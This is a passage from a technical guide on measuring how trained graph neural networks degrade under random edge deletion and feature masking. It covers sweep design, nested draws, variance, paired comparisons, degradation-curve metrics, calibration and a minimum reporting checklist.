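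*GUARD* (2022) argues that deletion is a minor threat because removing all of a node's edges at worst turns a GCN into an MLP, which is still fairly accurate. But a frozen GCN may do worse than an MLP because it learned its weights from averages over neighbours.

### Why a combined attack score cannot stand for deletion

Early work on attacks considered both adding and removing edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) limited the number of changes and distinguished direct attacks on a target node from attacks through other nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) tested additions and removals separately. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, adding 6 percent more edges lowered classification performance by over 23 percent, while removing edges lowered it less.

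In Chen and colleagues' results, the combined score exactly equals the addition score, so it would be the same even if deletion did no damage. Other attacks also rely mainly on adding edges. Zhang and colleagues gave each attack five changes per target node on a frozen GCN. On Cora, the 2018 attack Nettack averaged 3.86 additions and 1.14 deletions. Another attack, GOttack, changed the model's predictions for 85 percent of its targets on a network of 169,343 papers without deleting any edges.

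Zhang and colleagues also tested deletion alone. Their method searches for a small set of changes that flips a prediction, and they gradually raised the penalty on additions. With equal penalties on additions and deletions, it flipped 70 percent of the targets on Cora. When the penalty was too high for the budget to allow any additions, it flipped 42 percent. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes, flipped 49 percent with a smaller budget, so 42 percent cannot be the worst case for deletion.

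Deleting edges can be more effective than adding them. On Tree-Cycles, a synthetic graph whose classes depend on the structure around each node, a method that used almost only deletions flipped 74 percent of the targets, while GOttack, which used almost only additions, flipped 18 percent. A score that combines additions and deletions can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a particular deletion search would find.

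Subtracting one effect from the other does not work either, because the effects of deleting and adding edges don't simply add up. Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness*, changed edges at random and probably trained each model on the changed graph. On Cora, a GCN lost 6.9 points when they deleted half the edges, 10.8 when they added half as many new ones, and 24.4 when they did both, which is more than the sum of 17.7. One reason is that random edges make up a third of the graph after the addition alone, but half of it after both changes. *EvA* (2025) similarly notes that, in attacks, flipping two edges together can have the opposite effect from flipping each alone.

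Liang and colleagues report separate results for randomly deleting and randomly adding edges when the model is frozen. On Photo, the Amazon product network, a GCN reached 88.4 percent accuracy with half the edges deleted and 75.1 percent with the same number added, although the second figure varied widely between runs. On Cora, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 77.0 and 76.4 percent.

### Keeping message edges apart in link prediction

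In link prediction, the model predicts whether an edge joins two nodes, so some edges carry messages and others serve as the answers. The tester first sets aside the edges to predict, removes both directed entries for each one from the message graph, and deletes only from the remaining edges. If one direction of a test edge stayed in the graph, the model would receive part of the answer.

The graph-sampling study used 70 percent of the edges for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. The connected part of Cora has 5,069 edges, so about 3,548 carry messages if only the training edges are used for that. A deletion rate of 50 percent should remove 1,774 of these and none of the roughly 1,014 test edges. An edge deleted from the message graph is still a true link, so it must not be used as a "no edge" example.

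The test pairs should also stay the same at every deletion rate. On COLLAB, a collaboration network, the sampling study scored models by Hits@50, the share of true links that rank above all but the 50 highest-scoring false ones. A GCN scored 62.3 on the complete graph and 85.1 on a sample with a tenth of the nodes. Losing most of the graph probably did not make the task easier in itself, but the smaller sample may have come with fewer false pairs for each true link to outrank.

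## Running a controlled sweep over perturbation rates

A sweep tests a frozen model at increasing perturbation rates. Plotting its performance against the rate gives a degradation curve. If the trained weights, the test nodes or the random deletions also change from one rate to the next, the curve mixes their effects with the effect of the missing inputs. Most of the effort in running a sweep therefore goes into holding them fixed.

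### The procedure

1. Split the nodes into training, validation and test sets, and store the split. On a small graph, prepare several splits.
2. Tune each architecture on the clean graph, choosing settings such as depth and learning rate by clean validation performance alone.
3. Train each architecture several times with those settings, starting from different random seeds. Save the weights, freeze them and switch off dropout.
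4. Draw and store the random numbers that decide what goes missing. One complete set of numbers is a perturbation draw.
5. For each draw and rate, build the damaged graph once and run every frozen model on it, letting each model recompute its degrees and edge weights.
6. Save the predicted class and the class scores for every test node, labelled with the split, seed, draw and rate. Also save the share of edges or values that the mask really removed.
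7. Calculate all scores from the saved predictions.

A sweep with five splits, five seeds, 20 draws and 11 rates from 0 to 100 percent takes 25 training runs and 4,550 prediction runs per architecture. Each trained model is run 20 times at each of the nine intermediate rates and once at each endpoint, where only one outcome is possible. Prediction takes much less compute than training, so extra draws add little to the total.

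Recording the actual removal rate helps catch mistakes. In an inductive test on synthetic data, Ferrini and colleagues masked informative columns more often than others. A GNN that received zeros for missing values had the same F1 score, 0.968, at nominal rates of 0 and 10 percent, and the same score, 0.624, at 30, 40 and 50 percent. Its score then rose from 0.524 at 90 percent to 0.660 at 99 percent. Their original synthetic graph has only five features, so the mask may have hidden whole columns and stayed the same between some rates. A log of the hidden values would show whether this happened.

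### Nested draws

The simplest way to keep a draw consistent across rates is to give each undirected edge $e$ one random number $U_e$ between 0 and 1, and to delete the edge at rate $p$ if $U_e < p$:

$$D_p=\{e : U_e<p\}, \qquad p<q \;\Rightarrow\; D_p\subseteq D_q$$

If the same random draw is reused at every rate, every edge missing at a lower rate is also missing at a higher one. Going from 40 to 50 percent then only deletes another tenth of the original edges. With a fresh draw at each rate, half of all edges would on average switch between present and absent, and the curve could jump for reasons unrelated to the rate.

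Comparing $U_e$ with the rate amounts to an independent coin flip for each edge, so the number of deletions varies. To delete an exact number, sort the edges by $U_e$ and remove the required number from the bottom of the list. This is nested too. Suppose edges a to e have the numbers 0.08, 0.15, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.91:

| Rate | Coin flips delete | Exact count deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | a, b | a |
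| 0.4 | a, b | a, b |
| 0.6 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |
| 0.8 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| 1.0 | all | all |

The choice between deleting an exact number of edges and deleting each edge independently at random matters mainly on small graphs. At a rate of 0.5, independent deletion gives the share of deleted edges a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points on Cora, which has 5,278 edges, but 2.8 points on Texas, a small network of web pages with 325 edges. Deleting an exact number removes this variation and suits comparisons between models. Independent deletion is more realistic when links fail independently.

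The same method works for features, with one number for each value, column or node the tester might mask. If some values are more likely to go missing than others, each value has its own threshold $P_{ij}(p)$, and the draws stay nested as long as no threshold falls when the overall rate $p$ rises. A connected region grown node by node is nested if the source node and tie-breaking order stay fixed.

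Nesting also makes the points on one curve depend on each other. If a draw deletes an important edge at 10 percent, that edge is missing at every higher rate. A smooth curve from a single draw therefore doesn't show that the results are precise, so a tester still needs several draws.

### Choosing the rates

The grid should include rates of 0 and 1. At a rate of 0, the sweep code must reproduce the clean predictions exactly, so any difference points to an error. For GraphSAGE, this check also requires storing the neighbour sample. At a rate of 1, the model has no edges or no features left, so the result shows how well it performs with the other input alone.

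Steps of ten percentage points are a reasonable start, but they can miss a sharp drop in performance. On Cora with uniform masking, Ferrini and colleagues tested FP, a method that fills in missing features by spreading known ones along the edges. Its F1 fell from 0.860 with 90 percent of the values missing to 0.066 with 99 percent missing. Testing at 92, 94, 96 and 98 percent would show where it failed. F1 can also fall steeply at low masking rates. On the inductive synthetic data, masking all the features of 10 percent of the nodes lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.894 for the GNN that received zeros in place of the masked values, so rates of 2 and 5 percent would be useful there.

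One workable rule is to add a midpoint wherever the scores at two neighbouring rates differ by more than the smallest drop that matters to the user. Applying the rule to validation nodes and using the same final grid for every model avoids choosing rates that favour one model. Reusing the stored random numbers keeps the perturbations at the new rates consistent with the existing ones. Summary scores must then account for the uneven spacing between rates.

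### Splits, training seeds and draws

Three sources of variation affect a drop: which nodes are in the training and test sets, the random start of training, and which inputs go missing. With $S$ splits, $T$ training seeds per split and $R$ draws shared by all the models, the variance of the mean drop is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{ST}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{STR}$$

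where the last term covers models reacting differently to the same draw. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for splits and 1 point for each of the others. With five splits, five seeds and 20 draws, the standard error is 0.94 points. Raising the number of draws to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.92, whereas doubling the number of splits lowers it to 0.69. Many draws on a single trained model give a precise answer about that model and very little information about its architecture.

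Published error bars often combine these sources or leave one out. In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested GCNII, a deeper relative of GCN, on the web-page network Wisconsin. They retrained it on ten splits and averaged each score over five fixed contaminated versions of the graph at a rate of 0.3. For the unmodified model, the mean loss (lower is better) was 0.784 on clean data and 0.808 on contaminated data, with standard deviations of about 0.17. Those standard deviations reflect the splits and the retraining, but averaging hides how much the five versions differed. The gap of 0.024 is much smaller than the standard deviations, but each split has both a clean and a contaminated score, and the ten differences could vary far less than the scores themselves.

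### Paired comparisons

Even with one split, one trained model and one draw, the test set is only a sample of nodes. If a model classifies 80 percent of 1,000 test nodes correctly and the nodes are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about ±2.5 points.

Comparisons can be more precise than this because the same nodes appear on both sides. Suppose models A and B classify 78 and 76 percent of 1,000 test nodes correctly on the same damaged graph. Treating these results as two separate samples gives their difference a standard error of 1.9 points. If the saved predictions show that only A was right on 60 nodes and only B on 40, the other nodes cancel out and the standard error falls to 1.0 point. The same method works for the difference between two drops in accuracy. Each node's difference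 is A's loss minus B's, where a loss is 1 if the node changed from right to wrong, −1 if it changed from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ test nodes. With several draws, each node's differences should be averaged over the draws first, because 20 draws on 1,000 nodes do not make 20,000 independent nodes.

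Errors on a graph are probably not independent, because deleting one edge can change the predictions for several nearby nodes. If errors cluster in groups of $g$ nodes with correlation $r$ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(g-1)r$. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error in the first example rises from 1.3 to 1.7 points. Resampling whole communities of nodes instead of single nodes accounts for some of this dependence. One can also calculate one difference per split and measure how the differences vary, although splits of the same graph overlap and are not fully independent either. Neither method shows whether a result would hold on another graph.

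### Four protocols

| Protocol | Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, damaged test | Clean | Damaged at every rate | Loss when inputs fail after training |
| Matched damage | Damaged by one rule at one rate | Same rule and rate | Performance under a familiar pattern of gaps |
| Differing damage | Damaged by one rule and rate | Another rule or rate | Transfer between patterns of gaps |
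| Retraining at each rate | Damaged anew for every rate | Usually the same damaged graph | How much a model can still learn from what remains |

Only the clean-training protocol, which Guo and colleagues follow, tests a frozen model in the sense used here. Retraining at each rate produces a similar-looking curve, but each point comes from a different model. Ferrini and colleagues run this kind of sweep when they repeat their matched tests across rates.

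In *G-NAC*, Miller, Crawford and Stanley (2026) group data points by passing messages over a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. When they deleted up to half of each node's links and retrained the model, performance across a set of clustering tasks fell only slightly overall. It might have fallen further without retraining.

*Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can differ with and without retraining. Graph prompting adapts a pretrained GNN by training small additions to its input, called prompts, and a new classifier, while the GNN itself stays frozen. The experiment forced nearly all nodes to use the same one of several learned prompts, rather than removing inputs. With all learned parameters held fixed, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on Cora, 30.5 on Texas and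 22.0 on Wisconsin. Retraining under the same constraint recovered much of the loss on Cora and Wisconsin, and left a loss of about 5.2 points on Texas.

### When the gaps change between training and test

Ferrini and colleagues trained models on their four dense datasets with half the values missing under either the feature-dependent or the class-dependent rule, then tested them with 0, 25 or 50 percent missing at random. In most cases, a model scored lower with 25 percent missing at random than with 50 percent missing under the rule used in training.

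The table shows F1 scores on TADPOLE, the patient graph, after training with the class-dependent rule. GSPN is a probabilistic model of the features.

| Method | 50% missing, same rule | None missing | 25% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Zeros and flags | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Means | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Medians | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
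| FairAC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GSPN | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The first four methods did better with half the values missing in the familiar pattern than with complete data. Most of these scores have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 over five runs, so individual differences of a few hundredths are uncertain. A plausible explanation is that when gaps in the data depend on the class, a model can learn to use them as a clue to the label, and that clue is missing from both complete data and data with random gaps. The method with flags, which receives the positions of the gaps directly, lost the most of the four at 25 percent.

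Moving from 50 percent under the class-dependent rule to 25 percent at random changes both the rule and the rate. The last column separates the two effects. Changing the rule at an equal rate lowered the score of the model with zeros by about 0.06, and then reducing the random gaps from 50 percent to none raised it by only 0.03.

The experiment does not train models on clean data and then test them on masked data, and its complete-data column cannot serve as the clean baseline for that test. On the synthetic graph, the GNN with zeros scored 0.98 when it was trained and tested on complete data, but 0.81 on complete test data after training with feature-dependent gaps. On ELECTRIC, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.83. A sweep that started from the lower score would leave out the drop in score from training with gaps.

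### A frozen encoder with retrained parts

Wang and colleagues also swept the rates of edge deletion and feature masking on their own method, MINT. They froze the pretrained GNN but damaged the graph while loading the data, so the prompts and the classifier apparently adapted to the damage. The sweep is therefore closer to retraining at each rate than to testing a finished model. They deleted both directions of an edge together and masked features before any other processing. The table gives MINT's mean accuracy in percent over 30 splits, with one or five labelled nodes per class.

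| Dataset, labels per class | Clean | 80% of edges deleted | 80% of features masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1 | 53.5 | 42.3 | 35.8 |
| Cora, 5 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Texas, 1 | 53.4 | 47.0 | 32.7 |
| Texas, 5 | 64.4 | 60.6 | 30.4 |
| Wisconsin, 1 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 26.7 |
| Wisconsin, 5 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 48.5 |

Deleting four fifths of Wisconsin's edges hardly affected accuracy, but the sweep deleted only original edges, and MINT adds others between nodes with similar features. At the setting chosen for Wisconsin with five labels, each of the 251 nodes gets 80 added neighbours, or about 20,000 directed entries in total, compared with 1,030 in the original graph. Without the added edges, accuracy was 40.2 percent even on the clean graph, so the small effect of deletion mostly shows that MINT has another source of neighbours. The added edges depend on the features, which is consistent with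 the large losses under masking.

The Texas result with one label per class is less certain than it appears in the table. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across splits, so their mean has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the damaged scores vary as much, the 6.4-point drop has a standard error of 5.2 points in an unpaired comparison. Comparing clean and damaged scores within each split could settle whether the drop is real.

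### Errors in tuning and in the clean point

Tuning on test data makes scores too high. Wang and colleagues ranked each candidate setting by its mean test accuracy over the 30 splits. On Wisconsin with five labels, accuracy was 54.7 percent with ten added neighbours per node and 78.5 percent with 100. Part of that gap is surely real, but choosing the highest test score also rewards luck. If ten settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.3 points, the best would look about two points better than it was. In a robustness study, choosing settings on damaged test data would be worse, because the tester would be picking the model for its luck with those particular deletions.

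If clean and damaged data get separate hyperparameter searches, the curve may join results from two different models. Ferrini and colleagues treated the type of GNN layer as a hyperparameter and chose it again for each masking rule. On ELECTRIC, their method with flags used GIN layers under four rules and GraphSAGE layers under the label-dependent one. This is reasonable for finding the best model for each kind of gap, but the differences between rules partly reflect the change of layer. A sweep on a frozen model has to use the same hyperparameters throughout, chosen in one search on clean validation data.

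The clean score, at a rate of 0, must also come from the same trained models as the scores at higher rates. The masking rule cannot affect the score when nothing is missing, yet Ferrini and colleagues list two clean scores on Cora for PCFI, a method that fills gaps from nearby nodes. One is 0.882, beside the uniform results, and the other is 0.868, beside the results for other rules. When half the nodes lost all their features, PCFI scored 0.858, which is a drop of 2.4 percentage points from the first clean score but 1.0 from the second. The clean scores in MINT's sweep match those in its main comparison, which is sound only if the settings, splits and training seeds were the same at every rate. Computing the clean score with the sweep code and the saved weights avoids the problem.

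## Scoring and comparing the degradation curves

A sweep gives each model one score at each perturbation rate. When two models' curves cross, common ways of summarizing these scores can rank the models differently.

### Measures of a single curve

Let $P(p)$ be the mean performance in percent at perturbation rate $p$, always measured on the same test nodes. $P(0)$ is the clean score, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest rate in the sweep. The tester must also state a floor $F$, such as the accuracy of random guessing or of a graph-free baseline.

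| Measure | Formula | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at a rate | $P(p)$ | Percent | How much the model lost to get there |
| Drop | $P(0)-P(p)$ | Percentage points | Whether the model was any good to begin with |
| Relative drop | $\dfrac{P(0)-P(p)}{P(0)}$ | Percent of the clean score | The same, and the size of the loss in points |
| Normalised area under the curve | $\dfrac{1}{p_{\max}}\displaystyle\int_0^{p_{\max}} P(p)\,dp$ | Percent | The shape of the curve |
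| Rate at which a loss of $L$ points is reached | $\min\{p : P(0)-P(p)\ge L\}$ | Perturbation rate | Everything that happens at higher rates |
| Share retained above the floor | $\dfrac{P(p)-F}{P(0)-F}$ | Percent of the clean lead | How large that lead was |

A sweep measures only some rates, so the tester approximates the integral by joining neighbouring points with straight lines:

$$\text{Area}\approx\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\sum_i (p_{i+1}-p_i)\,\frac{P(p_i)+P(p_{i+1})}{2}$$

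This also handles unevenly spaced rates correctly. The relative drop depends on whether the tester calculates it from accuracy or from error. A fall from 98 to 96 percent cuts accuracy by 2 percent in relative terms but doubles the error. The retained share becomes unstable when the clean lead is small. On PubMed, where a GNN beat an MLP by only 0.2 points, a loss of one point would give a retained share of −400 percent.

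### An invented example

Models X and Y and their scores are made up. The floor of 74 percent stands for the accuracy of an MLP.

| | Rate 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 86 | 78 | 50 |
| Model Y | 80 | 79 | 77 | 70 |

| Measure | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at 0.75 | 40 points | 10 points | Y |
| Relative drop at 0.75 | 44% | 12.5% | Y |
| Area up to 0.75 | 78 | 77 | X |
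| Area up to 0.5 | 85 | 78.75 | X |
| Rate at which 5 points are lost | 0.28 | 0.57 | Y |
| Share retained above 74 at a rate of 0.5 | 25% | 50% | Y |

Ending the sweep at 0.5 instead of 0.75 widens X's lead over Y in area from 1 point to 6.25. The plain average of the four scores puts Y ahead, 76.5 to 76, because it gives the two end points as much weight as the others. A third model with scores of 84, 80, 76 and 72 would have the same area as X, 78, but would still score 72 percent at 0.75, where X scores 50.

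X is more accurate at every rate up to about 0.51 and Y is more accurate beyond that, so the choice should depend on how often each rate occurs. Suppose three quarters of the inputs are missing during outages and none are missing otherwise. If outages take up a share $q$ of the time, X averages $90-40q$ and Y averages $80-10q$, so Y is better only if outages take up more than a third of the time. The normalised area weights all rates up to $p_{\max}$ equally, but they are rarely equally common in a real system.

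Relative increase and absolute error can also rank real models differently. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested non-graph models that estimate one quantity from several sensors, under ten kinds of sensor fault. On a heart-rate dataset, the average error of ModernTCN, a convolutional network, rose from 2.4 beats per minute on clean data to 5.3 under faults. The error of XGBoost, which uses decision trees, rose from 9.5 to 12.4. ModernTCN had the largest relative increase of all the models on this dataset but still the smallest error under faults. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the clean error, the error under the worst fault and the worst relative increase side by side. The equivalent for a GNN is to report the clean score next to every drop.

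### Falling below a graph-free baseline

Deleting edges does not change the accuracy of an MLP that uses only node features, at any deletion rate, because edges are not part of its input. Ranking models only by their drop in accuracy would therefore put this MLP first, even if its accuracy were only 40 percent.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) describes a related problem in attacks, called "over-robustness", in which a prediction stays the same even though the changed edges have altered the right answer. In one setting where the edges matter, the over-robustness score was 28.4 percent for an MLP and 6.0 percent for a GCN. By contrast, when inputs are missing, the true labels stay fixed, so stability alone does not make a prediction wrong. The MLP is weak here because it never had the information in the edges.

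The baseline is more useful as a line on the plot. Once a GNN falls below it, an operator who knew edges were missing would do better to switch to the MLP. In the invented example, X crosses the 74 percent line at a deletion rate of 0.54 and Y at 0.61. At 0.75 the MLP beats both, so Y's small drop has little practical value there. Feature masking also lowers the MLP's accuracy, so the tester has to mask the MLP's input the same way and plot a second curve instead of a horizontal line.

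Coşkun and colleagues plotted such a line for their artificial graphs of two dense clusters. Their GCN fell below the MLP when they had deleted 70 percent of the edges at random, while GATv2 was still 2.6 percent ahead at 90 percent. When they isolated whole nodes instead, GATv2 kept its advantage until 11 of every 16 nodes had no edges. They appear to have trained a new model for each damaged graph, so these results are not for frozen models, and a frozen GCN might cross the line earlier.

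Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, turned the crossing into a score, the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the GNN's accuracy when an attacker may change a share $b$ of the edges, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the share at which the GNN's accuracy falls to the MLP's. The score was introduced because accuracy under attack keeps falling as the budget grows, which makes any maximum budget arbitrary. It was then rescaled so that 0 percent corresponds to the MLP and 100 percent to perfect accuracy. The rescaling still needs a maximum budget, because a perfect model never falls to the baseline. For random deletion, the natural maximum is deleting every edge.

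Before rescaling, the RAUC is 5.6 for X and 2.5 for Y. X scores higher because of its high clean accuracy, which the RAUC counts in full. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences with higher clean accuracy also had a higher RAUC and saw no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but part of that correlation follows from the formula. They also prevented their curves from rising, since an attacker with a larger budget can always use less of it. A tester who deletes edges at random should not do this, because the deletions may actually improve accuracy.

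A simpler option is to plot the gain over the baseline. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) does this for models that classify transactions using a transaction graph. It shows the difference in F1 between these models and one without graph information after removing 25 and 50 percent of the edges. Signals from GNNs still gave a positive gain at 50 percent, while the gain from graph proximity measures shrank fastest. The experiment recomputed all signals on the thinned graph, so it measures how much the remaining edges help rather than how much performance an already trained model loses when edges are deleted.

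Brandt and colleagues score a model by the lowest fault severity at which it does no better than always predicting the training mean. They take the minimum over all faults and all sensors, so a single bad combination determines the score. This reveals weaknesses that an average would hide, but a minimum over many tests is also sensitive to chance. In their study, differences between models were statistically significant for average error but not for this score.

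### Mean corruption error and its reference model

Dividing a model's error by that of a baseline became common through image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, to photographs at five severities each. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divided each model's error by that of AlexNet, an older image classifier, before averaging:

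$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the model's error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}$ is the reference model's error. AlexNet is the reference, so its mean corruption error (mCE) is 100 percent. The relative mCE subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, so it compares drops in accuracy instead of error rates. VGG-11 had an mCE of 93.5 and a relative mCE of 123.3. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but lost more accuracy between clean and corrupted images, as model X did compared with model Y.

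Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a different classifier as its reference, points out that a shared reference cannot change the order of models on any single corruption. It can still change their order on the average. In another invented example, model P has an error of 20 percent under masking and 40 percent under deletion, and model Q has 30 percent under both.

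| Reference model's errors (masking, deletion) | P's score | Q's score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 80% | 0.50 | 0.56 | P |
| 80%, 40% | 0.63 | 0.56 | Q |

If the reference model does badly under one kind of damage, that damage counts for less in the average. Scores computed with different reference models are also not comparable. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, the best score was 62.9 percent on one dataset and 85.0 percent on another, but each dataset had its own reference model.

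Under edge deletion, an MLP's error is constant, so dividing a GNN's average error by it only rescales the GNN's error. Under masking, the MLP's error rises, and a GNN can then get a good score simply because the MLP did badly. To avoid this, Brandt and colleagues divide by the error of the constant prediction. That error is the same for every fault, so harder faults still get higher scores.

### Changed predictions

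Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change. If 10 percent of the test nodes go from right to wrong and another 10 percent go from wrong to right, the drop is zero, but a fifth of the users get a different answer. The share of changed predictions among $m$ test nodes is

$$\text{Changed}(p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_v(p)\neq\hat y_v(0)\big]$$

where $\hat y_v(p)$ is the predicted class of node $v$ at rate $p$. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same comparison with the clean prediction for images with added noise. The total mixes good and bad changes, so the tester should split it into right to wrong, wrong to right, and one wrong class to another. An MLP scores zero on changed predictions under edge deletion, just as it does on the drop, so this measure needs the clean accuracy beside it too.

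Dang (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, designed an attack that changes a graph's edges to distort a GNN's confidence without changing its predicted classes. The attack had to account for edge changes that often flipped the class unintentionally.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among predictions made with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence, the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

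$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{m}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Dang's attack raised this error substantially while accuracy held steady. The attack used full access to the model to target specific edges, so random deletion may do much less harm. Still, the result shows that confidence scores can become less trustworthy even when the accuracy curve is flat.

Calibration error can also fall when a model gets worse. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), GNNs are often under-confident on ordinary test data, by an amount that correlates with node degree and homophily. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time with an average confidence of 70 percent. If deleting edges lowers its accuracy to 70 percent without changing its confidence, the gap disappears and its calibration improves.

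*HoTS* (2026) compares two calibration methods on perturbed graphs: temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one fitted number, and a variant that takes homophily into account. At an edge perturbation rate of 50 percent, the variant's expected calibration error changed by less than one percentage point on the homophilous graphs Cora and CS, while the error with plain temperature scaling rose more. On the heterophilous graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, calibration improved with both methods. However, the experiment refitted both methods on labelled nodes of each perturbed graph. An operator whose links have just failed would still be using the old fit, so a test of a frozen model should keep the original calibration fit too.

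### Rare classes and poorly connected nodes

A model's recall for a class is the share of the class's members that it finds. If a class makes up 5 percent of the test nodes and recall for it falls from 60 percent to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points. Recall can differ widely between classes even when no inputs are missing. Guo and colleagues cut the number of training examples in the rarer half of the classes to a tenth of the number in the largest class. On Cora, a GCN then had an average recall of 87.9 percent for the common classes and 41.3 percent for the rare ones.

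They also compared the fifth of test nodes with the most neighbours and the fifth with the fewest. The gap in accuracy for GFT, a pretrained graph model, was 14.6 points on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and 3.6 points on a network of photography products. Neither experiment deleted edges, so these gaps are the clean starting points from which a sweep would measure losses. If $G(p)$ is the accuracy of well-connected nodes minus that of poorly connected ones, then

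$$G(p)-G(0)=\text{Drop}_{\text{few}}(p)-\text{Drop}_{\text{many}}(p)$$

The tester should assign nodes to groups by their number of neighbours in the clean graph and keep the groups fixed. Otherwise, nodes that lose edges would move into the poorly connected group, and the comparison would cover different nodes at each deletion rate.

Calibration can also differ between groups. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) computed the ECE for the best-connected quarter of nodes, for each class, and for the largest community. Existing calibration methods lowered the overall error on Cora and PubMed, but the results varied between groups. Estimates for small groups need more test nodes or more draws to reach the same precision, so a tester may have to merge rare classes before reporting them.

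### One score or two for masking and deletion

A single robustness score is appealing in practice because an operator can deploy only one model and may face both failed sensors and broken links. If the frequency of each condition is known, the sensible score is expected performance, $\sum_k w_k P_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of time spent in condition $k$ and $P_k$ is the performance in that condition. The sum should include the clean condition, which will often have the largest weight.

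Without such frequencies, the weights are arbitrary. Averaging the drops at 50 percent masking and 50 percent deletion treats the two as equal amounts of damage, which they are not. A model that loses 2 points under masking and 20 under deletion has the same average drop as one that loses 11 under each, but the first is clearly the better choice for a sensor network with reliable links. Averaging also halves an MLP's drop under masking, because an MLP doesn't use edges and so loses nothing under deletion.

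Guo and colleagues do not merge results for added feature noise and edge deletion. In their tests, the graph model LLaGA was more robust to noise than to deletion, and the opposite was true of UniGraph2. They tested noise rather than masking, but the reason for keeping the results separate applies equally to masking. Scoring each model by its worst result instead of an average avoids choosing weights, but the score then depends on which tests are included, and one very severe test can decide every comparison.

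*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) includes a table that gives, for each attack, the accuracy of ten defended or undefended models, followed by a plain average, an average of the three highest accuracies and a weighted average. Readers can see when a summary depends on the choice of average.

A report should give the separate scores first and add a combined score only for a stated deployment with stated weights. Neither kind of score measures the effect of masking and deletion at the same time. A node with masked features depends more on its neighbours, so losing edges may hurt it more than expected from the two separate drops. If both failures can happen together, the tester has to apply them together, for example at every combination of three masking rates and three deletion rates.

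### A minimum report

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Whether weights and calibration stayed frozen; the rule, unit and placeholder for masking, or the rule for deletion |
| Curve | Performance at every rate, including 0, with confidence intervals that use the paired draws |
| Loss | Drop in points at one or two rates chosen in advance, next to the clean score |
| Area | The normalised area, $p_{\max}$ and the method of integration |
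| Graph-free baseline | Its own curve under the same damage, and the rate at which the GNN falls below it, or "no crossing" |
| Changed predictions | Shares going from right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to another wrong class |
| Calibration | ECE with the number of groups, and mean confidence minus accuracy, to show the direction of the error |
| Classes | Recall for each class, clean and damaged |
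| Node degree | Drop for the fifth of nodes with the fewest neighbours and the fifth with the most, grouped on the clean graph |
| Masking and deletion | Separate results; any combined score with its weights and the reason for them |

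## What tests of trained models have found

A trained GCN or GAT typically loses between half a point and five points of accuracy when half the edges are deleted at random. Masking half the features can reduce accuracy far more, but the most detailed masking results come from a single dataset, where GIN loses almost no accuracy.

### Twelve methods under edge deletion

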